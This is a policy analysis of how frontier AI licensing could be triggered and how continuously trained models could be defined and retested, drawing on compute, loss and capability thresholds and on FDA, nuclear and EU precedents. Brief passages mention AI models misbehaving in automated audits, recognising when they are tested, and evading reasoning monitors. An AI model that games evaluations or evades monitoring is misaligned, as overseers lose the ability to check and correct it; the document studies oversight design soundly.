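A jump of this size has happened before without better pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining results were about the same. GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

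### Release

Release is the easiest of the six triggers to observe, because officials don't have to measure anything and a company can't secretly sell a model to the public. But release comes last, and the example model is never released. If the developer changed its mind and applied for a licence on day 200, officials would first see the model 170 days after staff started using it.

A developer can avoid this trigger legally by selling only the model's results. The trigger still suits the risk of misuse by customers.

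### Training compute

A developer can calculate training compute from the size of the model and the amount of data, or from the number of chips and how long they run. It can do this before training starts, so officials can know by then which models a threshold will cover. None of the other measurements makes this possible so early with so little effort.

California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The example model's total is 7.5 × 10^25, so the law doesn't cover it.

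Real frontier models also fall below the line. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took considerably fewer. The figure includes post-training, according to another Anthropic executive's clarification to backslashN (2026), reported in *backslashN's Shortform*. Vladimir Nesov replied to that post that "most" leaves room for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more.

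Better training methods are the main reason a fixed compute threshold lets more capable models through over time. If new methods make training three times as efficient, a developer can use 10^26 operations to match a model that once needed 3 × 10^26, while the legal threshold stays the same. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's post, reports a further prediction that even a developer with no limit on the speed of its research might stay at the frontier without a training run above 10^26.

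Lawmakers could lower the threshold. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, proposes 10^25, which the example model would pass a sixth of the way through pretraining. That would bring the model under the law but would not reveal the jump, because officials who reviewed the model at that point would see only an early checkpoint, and nothing would prompt them to look again between days 30 and 90.

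The count itself is open to dispute. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, list questions that a statute would have to answer:

- Does the computing power used to generate synthetic training data count? SB 53 doesn't mention it. If the example developer used 3 × 10^25 operations for this, including them would raise the total to 1.05 × 10^26, just over the threshold.
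- If a run fails and restarts from an earlier checkpoint, does the repeated work count twice?
- If a covered model discovers a better architecture, does the law also cover a smaller model that uses it? The answer matters a great deal for automated AI research, where one model's main product may be a cheaper way to train the next.

States could answer these questions differently, so a model might need approval in one state but not another. That risk has grown since the paper appeared, because California, New York and Illinois have now enacted frontier AI laws, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes.

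Developers could also use each unanswered question to stay under the threshold. A developer could move work from training into data generation. It could also train several specialist models and merge them, as the K2 team did, then argue that each specialist counts separately. It could even improve results without further training. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that many models do better when they get more computing power to think about each question, and a training threshold doesn't count that computing power.

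### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and lower is better for both. If the model gave every correct token a probability of one half, its loss would be 0.69 and its perplexity would be 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

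To measure loss, the tester needs the model after pretraining but before reinforcement learning. A loss trigger therefore applies earlier than most capability tests. Unlike a compute trigger, it also accounts for more efficient training.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), released the company's loss figures and proposed perplexity as a shared measure. Developers would agree on common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and commit not to cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a replacement for today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test, but doesn't know what they will be. This uncertainty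 is a reason to use loss, because officials can't set a test threshold for an ability that nobody has thought to measure.

OpenAI could reach this range soon. Its released GPT-6.2 Astra had a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. At the faster rate, the company would go from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months, compared with about 17 months at the older rate. If a rule took a year to pass, developers could cross the first limit before then.

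Pachocki proposes a voluntary commitment, but a licensing law could use the same measure by requiring approval for any model whose loss falls below a set level. In reply, Kaplan accepts that loss is an excellent research tool but gives three reasons against using it as a limit.

The most important problem with using loss as the trigger is that it doesn't reflect the capability gained through reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, had the same loss on OpenAI's test, and o3's was almost the same. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o1 or o3 but a lower capability score.

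| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's version of ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. An authority that tracked only loss would have missed most of the progress in that time. It would also miss the whole capability jump in the example model, whose loss matches that of a model it has already approved.

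Kaplan's second reason is that developers could make their loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. They could change how training winds down at the end of pretraining, add other training objectives, or leave the model unfamiliar with the format of the test text. The finished model might be just as good after reinforcement learning, and customers don't choose models by their loss. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) thinks loss is harder to game than most alternatives, but agrees that a developer deliberately sabotaging the result could do it easily. If licensing delayed them by months, developers would have a strong reason to try.

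Even honestly reported loss figures need adjusting before they can be compared. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which gives them a lower loss per token and would bring them closer to any shared limit. Testers can largely correct this by dividing the total loss by the amount of text instead of the number of tokens. They also need to test every model on the same text, whereas OpenAI measured its loss on its own private code.

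The third reason is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which Kaplan considers more dangerous because a badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave. As evidence, Kaplan cites automated audits of four recent Claude models, in which misbehaviour scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, which had the strongest pretraining. This evidence is weak because it covers only four models, and Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan replies that the monitoring models will improve as well.

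Developers could also use a pause at the limit to find better ways to train, so the first model after the pause might be a bigger jump than the one the limit prevented.

Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding capability scores taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research and how far humans are still involved. Pachocki also wanted "other measurements", so their positions are closer than the exchange may suggest. They disagree mainly about which measurement should set the limit. The comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3 is enough to rule out loss as the only trigger for a licence, whoever is right about the safety of reinforcement learning.

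### Measured capability

A capability trigger applies when a model passes a set score on a broad index or on tests of a particular skill, such as hacking. Testers can run the tests on any checkpoint that can attempt the tasks. The European Union's AI Act relies mainly on compute to decide which models pose systemic risk, but it already lets the European Commission designate others for their capabilities, as CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* explains.

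Anthropic's scores show that such a trigger could apply to unreleased models. In Kaplan's data, the company's best released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. Three internal models dated August, September and November scored 175.8, 181.8 and 186.3. A law requiring approval at 180 would have covered the September model, although no released Claude model had reached that score by early December.

Every developer will eventually pass a fixed score, which will then no longer distinguish an ordinary update from a jump. A licence could instead require approval for any model that scores, say, more than 5 points above the last one approved. If Fable 5.2 had been the last approved model, the September model would have needed no review, but the November model would have, because it scored 6.9 points above Fable 5.2. The example model gains one point every three days, so it would pass the 5-point limit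 on day 45, halfway through reinforcement learning. Officials would learn of this only if someone tested the model around then, and how often to retest a changing model is a separate design choice.

Capability scores can still fail to show a jump. A general index may rise slowly while a model gets much better at one part of AI research. Kinniment and colleagues report that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure even as they improve quickly. Scores also leave out cost. If a new model is as capable as the old one but costs a tenth as much to run, its developer can put ten times as many copies to work on research for the same money, and the index won't change.

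Ball and Ramakrishnan object that nobody knows enough about which properties are dangerous, or how to measure them, to write them into a legal trigger. They also argue that much of the value of regulation comes from gathering evidence before clearly dangerous properties appear. Their objection is strong against a trigger such as "able to deceive its developer", but weaker against one based on gains on a general index. An index trigger only selects models for review, and the review then assesses whether they are dangerous.

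A developer could game a capability trigger by making its model look weak. Kaplan argues that this is harder than gaming loss, since the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about it, but that applies only to models on the market. A developer that never sells the model could submit a version with poor tools or too little computing power and give its own researchers the full version. Even honest testers get different results from different setups. Anthropic, for example, tested its own models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's models in their public configuration. The law would have to require developers to test with the same tools and computing power their staff get, and to give outside evaluators enough access to check.

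### The start of internal use

This trigger covers the event that matters most for capability jumps inside a developer. Kaplan confirms that the internal model with the lowest loss in Anthropic's data is also the strongest one the company is using internally. In December 2026, the trigger would therefore have applied to a model that outsiders could not buy.

Officials would measure the event using the developer's records of who or what can run the model, how much computing power it uses, and which systems it can change. As with the research exemptions, they would find it hard to distinguish real research use from the runs needed to train and test the model.

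Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, face the same problem in a proposal to limit the compute that companies spend on improving AI. Companies could relabel their work to avoid the definition, so Westover and Sheffield would rather count harmless work than exclude work that speeds up AI progress. They also ignore activities that need very little compute. A licence could do the same by treating any use that takes more than a small amount of compute as internal deployment, unless the developer can show that it is safety work or testing for the licence.

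Lawmakers could also base the trigger on how much of a developer's research AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking this share, along with how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute. The measure would show growing dependence on AI even if no single model caused it. But it covers the whole company, so officials couldn't use it to identify which model to review, and a developer could lower the figure by having people formally approve work that AI had done.

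A trigger that applied only to first use would also miss later improvements. In the example, staff start using the model on day 30, when it is no better than the approved one, so officials would probably approve that checkpoint. By day 90, the same model would be 20 points stronger, but the trigger would not apply again. A developer could exploit this by introducing each new model early, while it was still weak.

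### Characteristics of the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to cover large developers instead of individual models. The trigger could be a company's total annual spending on AI research or on compute. They compare this to the regulation of banks and insurers, whose risky products also change too quickly for product-by-product rules.

The paper's case for a company trigger rests partly on how poorly compute tracked capability even in 2024 and 2025. OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1's release, though it almost certainly took too little compute to reach the usual threshold. A company trigger would have covered both models without anyone counting operations. It also suits risks that aren't tied to one model, such as the theft of training methods or sabotage by an insider. It would apply to few companies, since the paper estimates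 that five to ten US firms were building frontier systems.

Kaplan's evidence strengthens this argument. A single training run may need fewer than 10^26 operations, but developers also use huge amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, and annual spending includes all of this. Developers rely on experiments to turn a strong internal model into a stronger successor, so a company's total spending is probably a better guide to its potential for fast internal gains than the size of any one run.

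The main objection to using this trigger for licensing is that it isn't tied to a particular moment. The example developer is covered before pretraining starts and is still covered on day 90, but its spending doesn't change when the model's capabilities jump. Suspending a company-wide licence over one model could also stop everything else the company does. Ball and Ramakrishnan avoid this problem by leaving open which duties should follow from coverage, and much of what they have in mind concerns a company's procedures.

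Company size can also be the wrong criterion. More efficient training lets smaller companies build models that once required a large company's budget, and these companies could escape the rule. A rich company that trains only modest models would still have to comply. Covering such a company does little harm if it only has to file reports, but does much more if it has to wait for approval.

Companies can stay under spending thresholds by splitting research between affiliates, paying a partner to do it, or recording it as product development. The law can counter this by counting affiliates' spending together and defining research spending broadly.

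### Combinations that would catch the example model

How a law combines its triggers matters as much as which ones it uses. If a law covers only models that meet two tests, a model that fails either one is exempt. California's 2024 bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, worked this way after lawmakers added a minimum training cost of $100 million to its compute threshold of 10^26 operations. The change kept cheap models exempt as computing prices fell, but it couldn't extend the bill to models below the compute threshold.

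| Combination | When it first covers the example model | New review after the jump? |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million, as for SB 53's heaviest duties | Never | No |
| More than 10^25 operations and either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending, as Anthropic proposes | During pretraining | No |
| More than 10^26 operations or a lower loss than any approved model | Never | No |
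| Large research spending, with review at first internal use | Day 30 | No |
| Large research spending, with review at first internal use and after every 5-point gain | Day 30 | Yes, from day 45 |

In the last combination, spending determines which companies must keep records and test their models. First internal use determines when a new model needs approval, even if the model is cheaper and its score hasn't changed. The 5-point limit determines when an approved model needs another review. If staff could use only approved checkpoints, they could keep working with the day-30 version while reinforcement learning continued and officials examined the stronger one.

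Officials can use loss and compute as advance notice. If a developer had to report a planned training run above 10^25 operations, or a loss lower than that of any approved model, officials could prepare their tests before reinforcement learning began. Reporting would not have to delay the developer, so it would be less tempted to manipulate the figures than under a limit.

This combination would still miss a small company that reached the same capability on a small budget. Lawmakers could cover well-funded start-ups by extending it to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^25 operations. The extended rule would still not cover the K2 model, and as training becomes more efficient, it would miss stronger models too.

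## Defining the licensed model when training does not stop

A limit on gains since the last approval only works if everyone knows what the authority approved. The simplest approach is for the developer to submit a file of the model's weights and for the approval to cover only those weights. Officials could record a cryptographic hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if even one weight changes, and check later that the developer is still running the same weights.

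### Why approving one file fails

Approving a specific file is too strict about some changes. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights repeatedly, and each adjustment makes a new file. The K2 team published 68 checkpoints of a single model, which went through many more versions during training. Developers also quantise models, which means storing the weights at lower precision to make the model cheaper to run. This changes the file's hash even though the model gets no better and may get slightly worse.

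A definition based on the weights file is too lenient about changes outside the file, because much of what a model can do depends on them. A model with permission to launch training runs can do research that the same weights can't do in a chat window. Extra computation at run time can also improve results. Suppose a model solves a certain engineering problem in 20% of attempts, and an automatic test can recognise a correct solution. The chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. Real attempts often fail for the same reason, so the gain is usually smaller, but the developer gets it without changing the weights.

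Copies are a further problem because, as Kwon and Casper point out, one assessed system can fork into several variants, each adapted to a different job and changing in its own way. Companies have to keep a commercial product fairly stable because customers depend on it, but they can change an internal model every day. A model might pass its review and then train on the company's own code, which would make it much better at navigating the company's systems. Kwon and Casper call this gap static compliance, meaning that the law assesses a model at fixed points while the model keeps changing between them.

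Training after pretraining can produce the largest changes in a model. A licensing authority that treated models with equal pretraining as the same model would have counted OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 as one model.

### Four things an authority could license

- **A checkpoint:** the licence covers one set of weights.
- **A model family:** the licence covers a pretrained model and everything the developer later makes from it by further training, fine-tuning or merging.
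- **A system:** the licence covers the weights together with the tools, permissions and run-time computing power that the model gets.
- **A training process:** the licence covers a plan that sets out the data, methods, scale and safety tests, and any model trained according to the plan counts as approved.

The table shows which later changes would need a new review if the licence contained no other limits.

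| Change after approval | Checkpoint | Family | System | Training process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another month of reinforcement learning | Review | No review | Review | No review if the plan includes it |
| Fine-tuning on the company's code | Review | No review | Review | No review if the plan includes it |
| New tools, same weights | No review | No review | Review | No review |
| Ten times the computation per question | No review | No review | Review | No review |
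| A new pretraining run | Review | Review | Review | No review if it repeats the plan |

A system licence catches the most changes, but it could require a review every time an engineer connects a new tool. It can also be hard to say where an internal system ends. Kwon and Casper note that such a system may call on other models and modify the code they depend on.

A family licence is much easier to run, but on its own it allows unlimited growth. A process licence suits continuous training best because it doesn't need a final version. However, a training plan can produce surprising results, as it did with Claude Mythos Preview, and officials who had approved that plan would have unknowingly approved the jump in capability.

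These options work better together. The law could make the developer responsible for the whole model family, use one reviewed checkpoint as the reference for measuring gains, and list the tools, permissions and run-time computing power that officials assumed when they tested it. Lawmakers could then decide separately which changes to allow in advance.

Even a model family has unclear boundaries. A developer can train a new model on a licensed model's outputs, giving it many of the same skills without copying any weights. Requiring a separate licence for the new model would be safer than letting it inherit the old approval.

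### The EU's definition of one model

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) come close to the family approach. They count a model's lifecycle from the start of its large pretraining run, the main run that builds its general abilities, and include anything the developer does to the model afterwards, before or after release. The Commission chose this broad definition because distillation, quantisation and merging make it hard to say where one model stops and another begins.

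This works in the EU because the duties last as long as the model does. The developer must assess systemic risk continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. It must also keep a running total of the computing power it uses for training. If later training takes the total past 10^25 operations, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, even if the original run was well below that.

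Copying the Commission's definition into a licensing law would be risky. Approval applies to a model, so if the early checkpoint and the much stronger final version are legally the same model, approving the first would also approve the second. The definition treats the example model from the previous section as one model throughout, even though it was equal to the last approved model on day 30 and 20 points stronger on day 90.

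A company that modifies another developer's model becomes responsible for the result as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that this threshold never applies to the original developer.

The Commission made the threshold relative because training a larger model on the same amount of data takes more computation. With the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, the size of the model cancels out:

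modification compute ÷ original compute = new tokens ÷ original tokens

So for ordinary training, the test is whether the new data amounts to more than a third of the old. This is a poor measure of what the model learned from the new data. The K2 team's mid-training, which included records of AI agents at work, used about an eighth as many tokens as pretraining. Another company doing the same mid-training would have stayed well below the one-third threshold.

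The same problem arises with the example model's reinforcement learning, which took 1.5 × 10^25 operations over 90 days, or 25% of the pretraining total. An outside company could have made the whole 30-point gain without becoming a provider. But if the company didn't know the original figure and couldn't estimate it, the guidelines would set the threshold at a third of 10^25 operations, and the company would have used more than four times that amount.

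The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications met its one-third compute threshold in 2025 and describes the threshold as forward-looking. In its FAQ, it presents the high threshold as a way to spare most companies that fine-tune models, which is a reasonable aim for small firms adapting someone else's product. But Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports cases in which fine-tuning materially changed a model's capabilities with far less than a third of the compute. A licensing law that used the same fraction for frontier developers would miss most of the changes that matter.

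### Who decides that a change is material

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has more detailed rules on change. It treats a "model" as a group of versions. A developer assessing risk has to consider the most advanced versions, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. This would stop a developer from submitting only the safest variant.

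Measure 1.2 of the code requires the developer to run light evaluations, such as automated tests, at "appropriate trigger points" throughout the model's life. These points can depend on time, training compute, stage of development, run-time compute, or the tools and access the model gets. The developer picks them and justifies them in its safety framework. METR (2025) offers a template framework that sets trigger points for both light and full evaluations.

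Measure 7.6 requires the developer to update its report to the AI Office if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The examples include further post-training, new tools and more run-time compute, so the code covers changes that a file hash would miss. The update involves a full risk assessment, but its timing depends on who gets the new version:

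- If the developer puts a deliberate change on the market, it has to finish the assessment first.
- For other changes, including internal ones, it should finish within "a reasonable amount of time".
- Its most capable models on the market need an updated report at least every six months, with exceptions for models that haven't changed, that a stronger model will join on the market within a month, or that are no riskier than one already assessed.

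A developer could therefore improve an internal model, use it straight away and assess it later. The six-month deadline doesn't apply to a model that was never on the market. Even for released models, six months is a long time, since time horizons roughly triple in that period on METR's trend.

Kwon and Casper mainly object that the developer judges whether a change is material. It could treat each small change as immaterial and never look at the total. The code's wording gives some protection, because the test is whether the safety case in the last report still holds, and forty small changes can undermine that case even if no single change does. But the code never states this outright, and officials would have to notice the pattern before they could object.

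California's SB 53 leaves more to the developer. As Kwon and Casper quote it, a developer's framework must explain how the company determines when its models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". The law doesn't define a substantial modification or specify which earlier version to compare with. The developer must publish changes to its framework within 30 days, but this deadline doesn't cover changes to the model. New York's act has the same provisions.

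Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and then fine-tunes and connects to new tools every day in February. By March it may be much more capable, even though no single change met the company's own criteria. The state would receive the next quarterly report, but that contains a summary, not the test data.

Regulators can also find it hard to compare developers' reports. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats when testing for biological risks. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents and run its own evaluations. But Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* that the Office still enforces the rules partly against criteria that developers define,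 such as when testing is complete. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. Officials could then see when a company compares each version only with the one before, but the taxonomy would not stop the company from doing so.

### How small updates add up

Suppose a licence requires a developer to report any update that lengthens a model's time horizon by more than 5%, and the developer makes forty updates of 3% each. It never has to report one, but together they multiply the time horizon by 1.03^40, or about 3.3. A model that started with a 27-hour horizon would end with one of about 88 hours.

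A better rule measures the gain from the last version that officials reviewed. If the limit is 20%, six updates bring the model to 19.4% above that version, and the seventh would bring it to 23%. The developer has to get the seventh version reviewed, and it becomes the new reference once officials approve it.

| Updates so far | Horizon compared with the first version | Reports under the 5% rule | Reviews under the 20% rule |
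|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.19 times | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 1.23 times | 0 | 1 |
| 14 | 1.51 times | 0 | 2 |
| 21 | 1.86 times | 0 | 3 |
| 40 | 3.26 times | 0 | 5 |

The review has to come before staff use the seventh version, otherwise the limit is effectively 23%. Officials also have to judge whether each version is acceptable in itself. If they checked only that the gain since the last review was modest, they could approve five modest gains in a row and end up with a model 2.8 times as capable as the first.

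The code already uses a fixed reference in one place. A developer can skip some duties if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which means, among other things, that it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences. The reference model must have gone through a full assessment or have been on the market before the code appeared. A developer therefore can't compare model C with model B if B qualified only by being similar to model A. The developer has to compare C with A, which stops small differences from building up along the chain.

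Percentages make sense for time horizons but not for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has no natural zero. Gains on that index add up instead of multiplying, so forty one-point updates would each stay below a 5-point threshold per update but together add 40 points. A limit on total points gained since the last review solves this in the same way.

Measuring the total gain also makes random error less of a problem. If repeated tests of an unchanged model vary with a standard deviation of 5%, the difference between two results has a standard deviation of about 7%. Testers couldn't reliably detect a 3% update, even if the developer was honest, but a 20% gain is nearly three times that standard deviation. Developers would still have to report every test run, or they could repeat a test until they got a low score.

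Each variant should count from its nearest reviewed ancestor, so that making a copy doesn't reset the total. A merged model may have several reviewed ancestors, and comparing it with the weakest is the most cautious choice. The authority should also review variants together, because five variants could each stay below the limit while improving at different parts of AI research, and a system that used all five might be far more useful than any one of them.

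A limit on capability gains doesn't cover every dangerous change. An update could remove safeguards or make the model more likely to ignore instructions without improving its scores. Such changes need separate tests and a separate reporting requirement.

### Choosing when to retest

Officials can schedule tests by time, added compute or measured gain. If they approve the example model's day-30 checkpoint, later versions exceed a 5-point gain limit on day 45.

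A fixed interval is the easiest schedule to enforce because nobody can dispute the date. But with a test every 90 days, officials would next test the model on day 120, 75 days after it passed the limit. A shorter interval would help but would waste effort on models that had barely changed.

A schedule based on compute follows the developer's activity more closely. The example model uses about 1.7 × 10^23 operations a day in reinforcement learning, so a test after every 10^24 operations would come every six days. The test on day 48 would be the first to find a gain above 5 points. If the developer doubled its chips, the tests would come twice as often. However, gains from new tools or more computation at run time would not trigger a test, and more efficient training would let the model improve further between tests.

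Kwon and Casper also suggest a limit on the total compute spent running an internal model. They think it would be harder to game than a rule based on what the model does, though it may not track risk closely. A developer that used a model heavily would at least have to come back for review.

Measured gain is the most relevant quantity, but measuring it requires testing the model. A workable schedule would use short automated tests to decide when a full review is due. The developer would run these tests after a set amount of training compute or a set number of days, whichever came first, and again whenever it gave the model important new tools, permissions or run-time compute. A full review would follow when the total gain passed the limit. Measure 1.2 already allows such a schedule, but a licence would have to set the numbers itself.

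The size of the limit depends on how fast officials can work. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days, or four weeks, appropriate for most full evaluations. With a 20% limit, a model that improved in line with METR's trend would need a new review after about 29 days, almost as soon as testers had finished the last one. If the pace doubled, the model would reach the next limit when they were about halfway through. A 50% limit would give them about 64 days at the current pace, but would also allow larger jumps. METR's trend covers many models, so a particular model could improve more slowly or much faster.

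### What tests of checkpoints cost and miss

Fully evaluating every checkpoint is not feasible. At 20 business days each, one team would need more than five years to evaluate the 68 published K2 checkpoints one at a time. Short automated tests require much less work, but they reveal less about what a skilled team could get the model to do, and tests of long tasks take time even when no human is involved.

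The developer can copy a checkpoint for testing and keep training. But the example model would gain about nine points during a four-week review, so the approved version would always be out of date. If the licence allows staff to use only the approved version, this lag is intended. The lag also means that each review leaves a stronger model on the developer's servers, which staff will be tempted to use.

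Checkpoint tests can also give misleadingly low results. A model straight out of pretraining hasn't been trained on long tasks, so it may fail at things it could learn quickly. Testers can partly correct for this by fine-tuning the checkpoint and giving it good tools, as the code requires for full evaluations. But a few days of this can't reproduce three months of reinforcement learning, so a low score early in training isn't a reason to skip later tests.

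Merging models can bypass the testing schedule entirely. The K2 team combined five specialist models in a few minutes, using too little computation to trigger any test based on compute. Tests of the five specialists would not have shown what the merged model could do. The simplest safeguard is to require a test result for the exact version that staff will use, however the developer made it. This also prevents a developer from testing a weak checkpoint and then using a stronger one from a few days later.

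That safeguard depends on having a fixed version. If a developer lets a model keep learning while it works, the version in use changes constantly and officials need a safety margin. Suppose the model gains one point every three days, is tested every six days, and each test takes three days to return results. It could gain three points before anyone found out, so keeping it within a five-point limit would mean starting the review at two points. The developer would then have to freeze the model or return to the last approved version until officials decided.

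## Choosing between case-by-case review and pre-authorised limits

After officials have fixed a reference version and a test schedule, they must decide which changes a developer may make without asking. Under case-by-case review, the developer needs permission to use each new version. Under a licence with pre-authorised limits, also called a capability envelope, it needs a new review only for versions that fall outside the agreed limits.

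### From application to renewal

Case-by-case review would work like this:

1. The developer submits one version, with the tools, permissions and computing power it will have, and describes what staff will use it for.
2. Officials test that version and check the developer's safeguards.
3. The authority approves the version, refuses it or attaches conditions. Until then, the developer may run it only for testing.
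4. Staff use the approved version. After a substantial modification, meaning a change large enough that the earlier approval no longer covers the model, the developer applies again.
5. When the licence expires, officials retest the version, because tests may have improved and staff may have found new uses for it.

Pre-authorised limits move most of the work to the beginning:

1. The developer submits a reference version and a plan, which lists the kinds of changes it intends to make, the limits it will respect and the tests that will show whether it has.
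2. Officials test the reference version. They also judge whether the safeguards would still be adequate for a model right at the limits.
3. The developer tests each new version, files the results, and starts using the version if it is within the limits.
4. A version outside the limits stays out of use until officials have reviewed it. If they approve it, it becomes the new reference.
5. At renewal, officials compare the test results with what happened in use, and set new limits.

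The hardest part of setting pre-authorised limits is judging a model that nobody has built yet. Officials can approximate that model by training the reference version on the dangerous task, or by having skilled people try to get round the safeguards, but neither method is as good as testing the real model.

### Medical devices

US law already lets makers of medical devices get future changes approved in advance. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4*, which Congress added in December 2022, a manufacturer needs no new application for a change consistent with a "predetermined change control plan" that the FDA has approved. The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so the manufacturer can always stay with the original.

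The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that plans for devices that use AI have three parts. The first describes each planned change and the performance it should produce. The second, the modification protocol, covers the data, the retraining method, the tests with their pass marks, and how updates reach users. The third is an assessment of the changes' benefits and risks.

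A company whose software reads medical scans might plan to retrain it on scans from new patients, or to accept images from another make of scanner. After retraining, it runs the agreed tests and can issue the update if the software passes. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) stresses that the company has to follow the plan exactly. It will need a new submission for any change that isn't in the plan or can't meet the pass marks. It also generally needs one to change the plan itself, including to widen the limits. Departing from the plan generally makes the device illegal to sell, and the FDA can ask for a seizure or an injunction.

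The FDA wants plans to contain only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. It will consider updates that software makes automatically, but suggests setting boundaries on them. It also expects the device to keep its intended use, because most changes to that use would be hard to assess in advance.

That last condition makes the comparison with frontier AI difficult. A developer could easily list quantisation or fine-tuning on its own code as planned changes. It could also list another month of reinforcement learning, but a general-purpose model has no narrow intended use from which officials could work out which effects to test for.

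### Nuclear reactors

The nuclear rule starts from the effects of a change. Under the eCFR's *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments*, the operator of a US reactor may alter the plant or its procedures without permission unless the change affects the technical specifications in its licence or meets any of eight criteria:

- Four concern accidents and equipment malfunctions that the plant's safety analysis already covers. The operator needs approval if the change would make them more than minimally more likely or more harmful.
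- Two concern the unexpected. The operator needs approval if the change could cause a different type of accident, or a malfunction with a different result, from any it has evaluated.
- One applies when a change would exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that hold in radioactive material.
- One applies when the operator departs from the approved method of safety analysis.

When a change meets none of the criteria, the operator keeps a written record of why and reports the change to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which must receive such reports at least every 24 months. If a change meets any of the criteria, the operator must apply for a licence amendment, which the NRC decides case by case. The NRC's *10 CFR 50.59 Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001), part of its inspection manual, explains which changes need a written evaluation and which need prior approval.

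The two criteria for unexpected effects are the most useful for AI, because they apply to dangers nobody has listed. The other criteria depend on a mature safety analysis. An AI developer can't say whether an update makes sabotage "more than minimally" more likely without an estimate of how likely sabotage was before.

An AI version of the rule would also need a period shorter than 24 months, because on METR's trend, time horizons would grow about 100-fold in that time. It would need a fixed reference for judging changes as well. The operator currently judges each change against a safety analysis that includes changes it has already made under the rule, so small changes can add up.

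### Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Under Article 43, a company must repeat its conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the act's requirements, after a substantial modification. This applies even if the modified system stays with its current user, so the wording is a good model for a licence that covers internal use.

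Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that keep learning. Changes to these systems don't count as substantial if the provider specified them in advance and included them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 adds that the conformity assessment must have covered them.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) interprets this as an envelope, because the changes must stay within limits set in the original risk assessment. CERRE is a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft. The paper notes that providers can choose strategically how broad to make the first assessment, since a broad one leaves fewer changes to reassess later. A frontier developer would have the same incentive to ask for wide limits, so the authority would need the power to refuse a vague plan.

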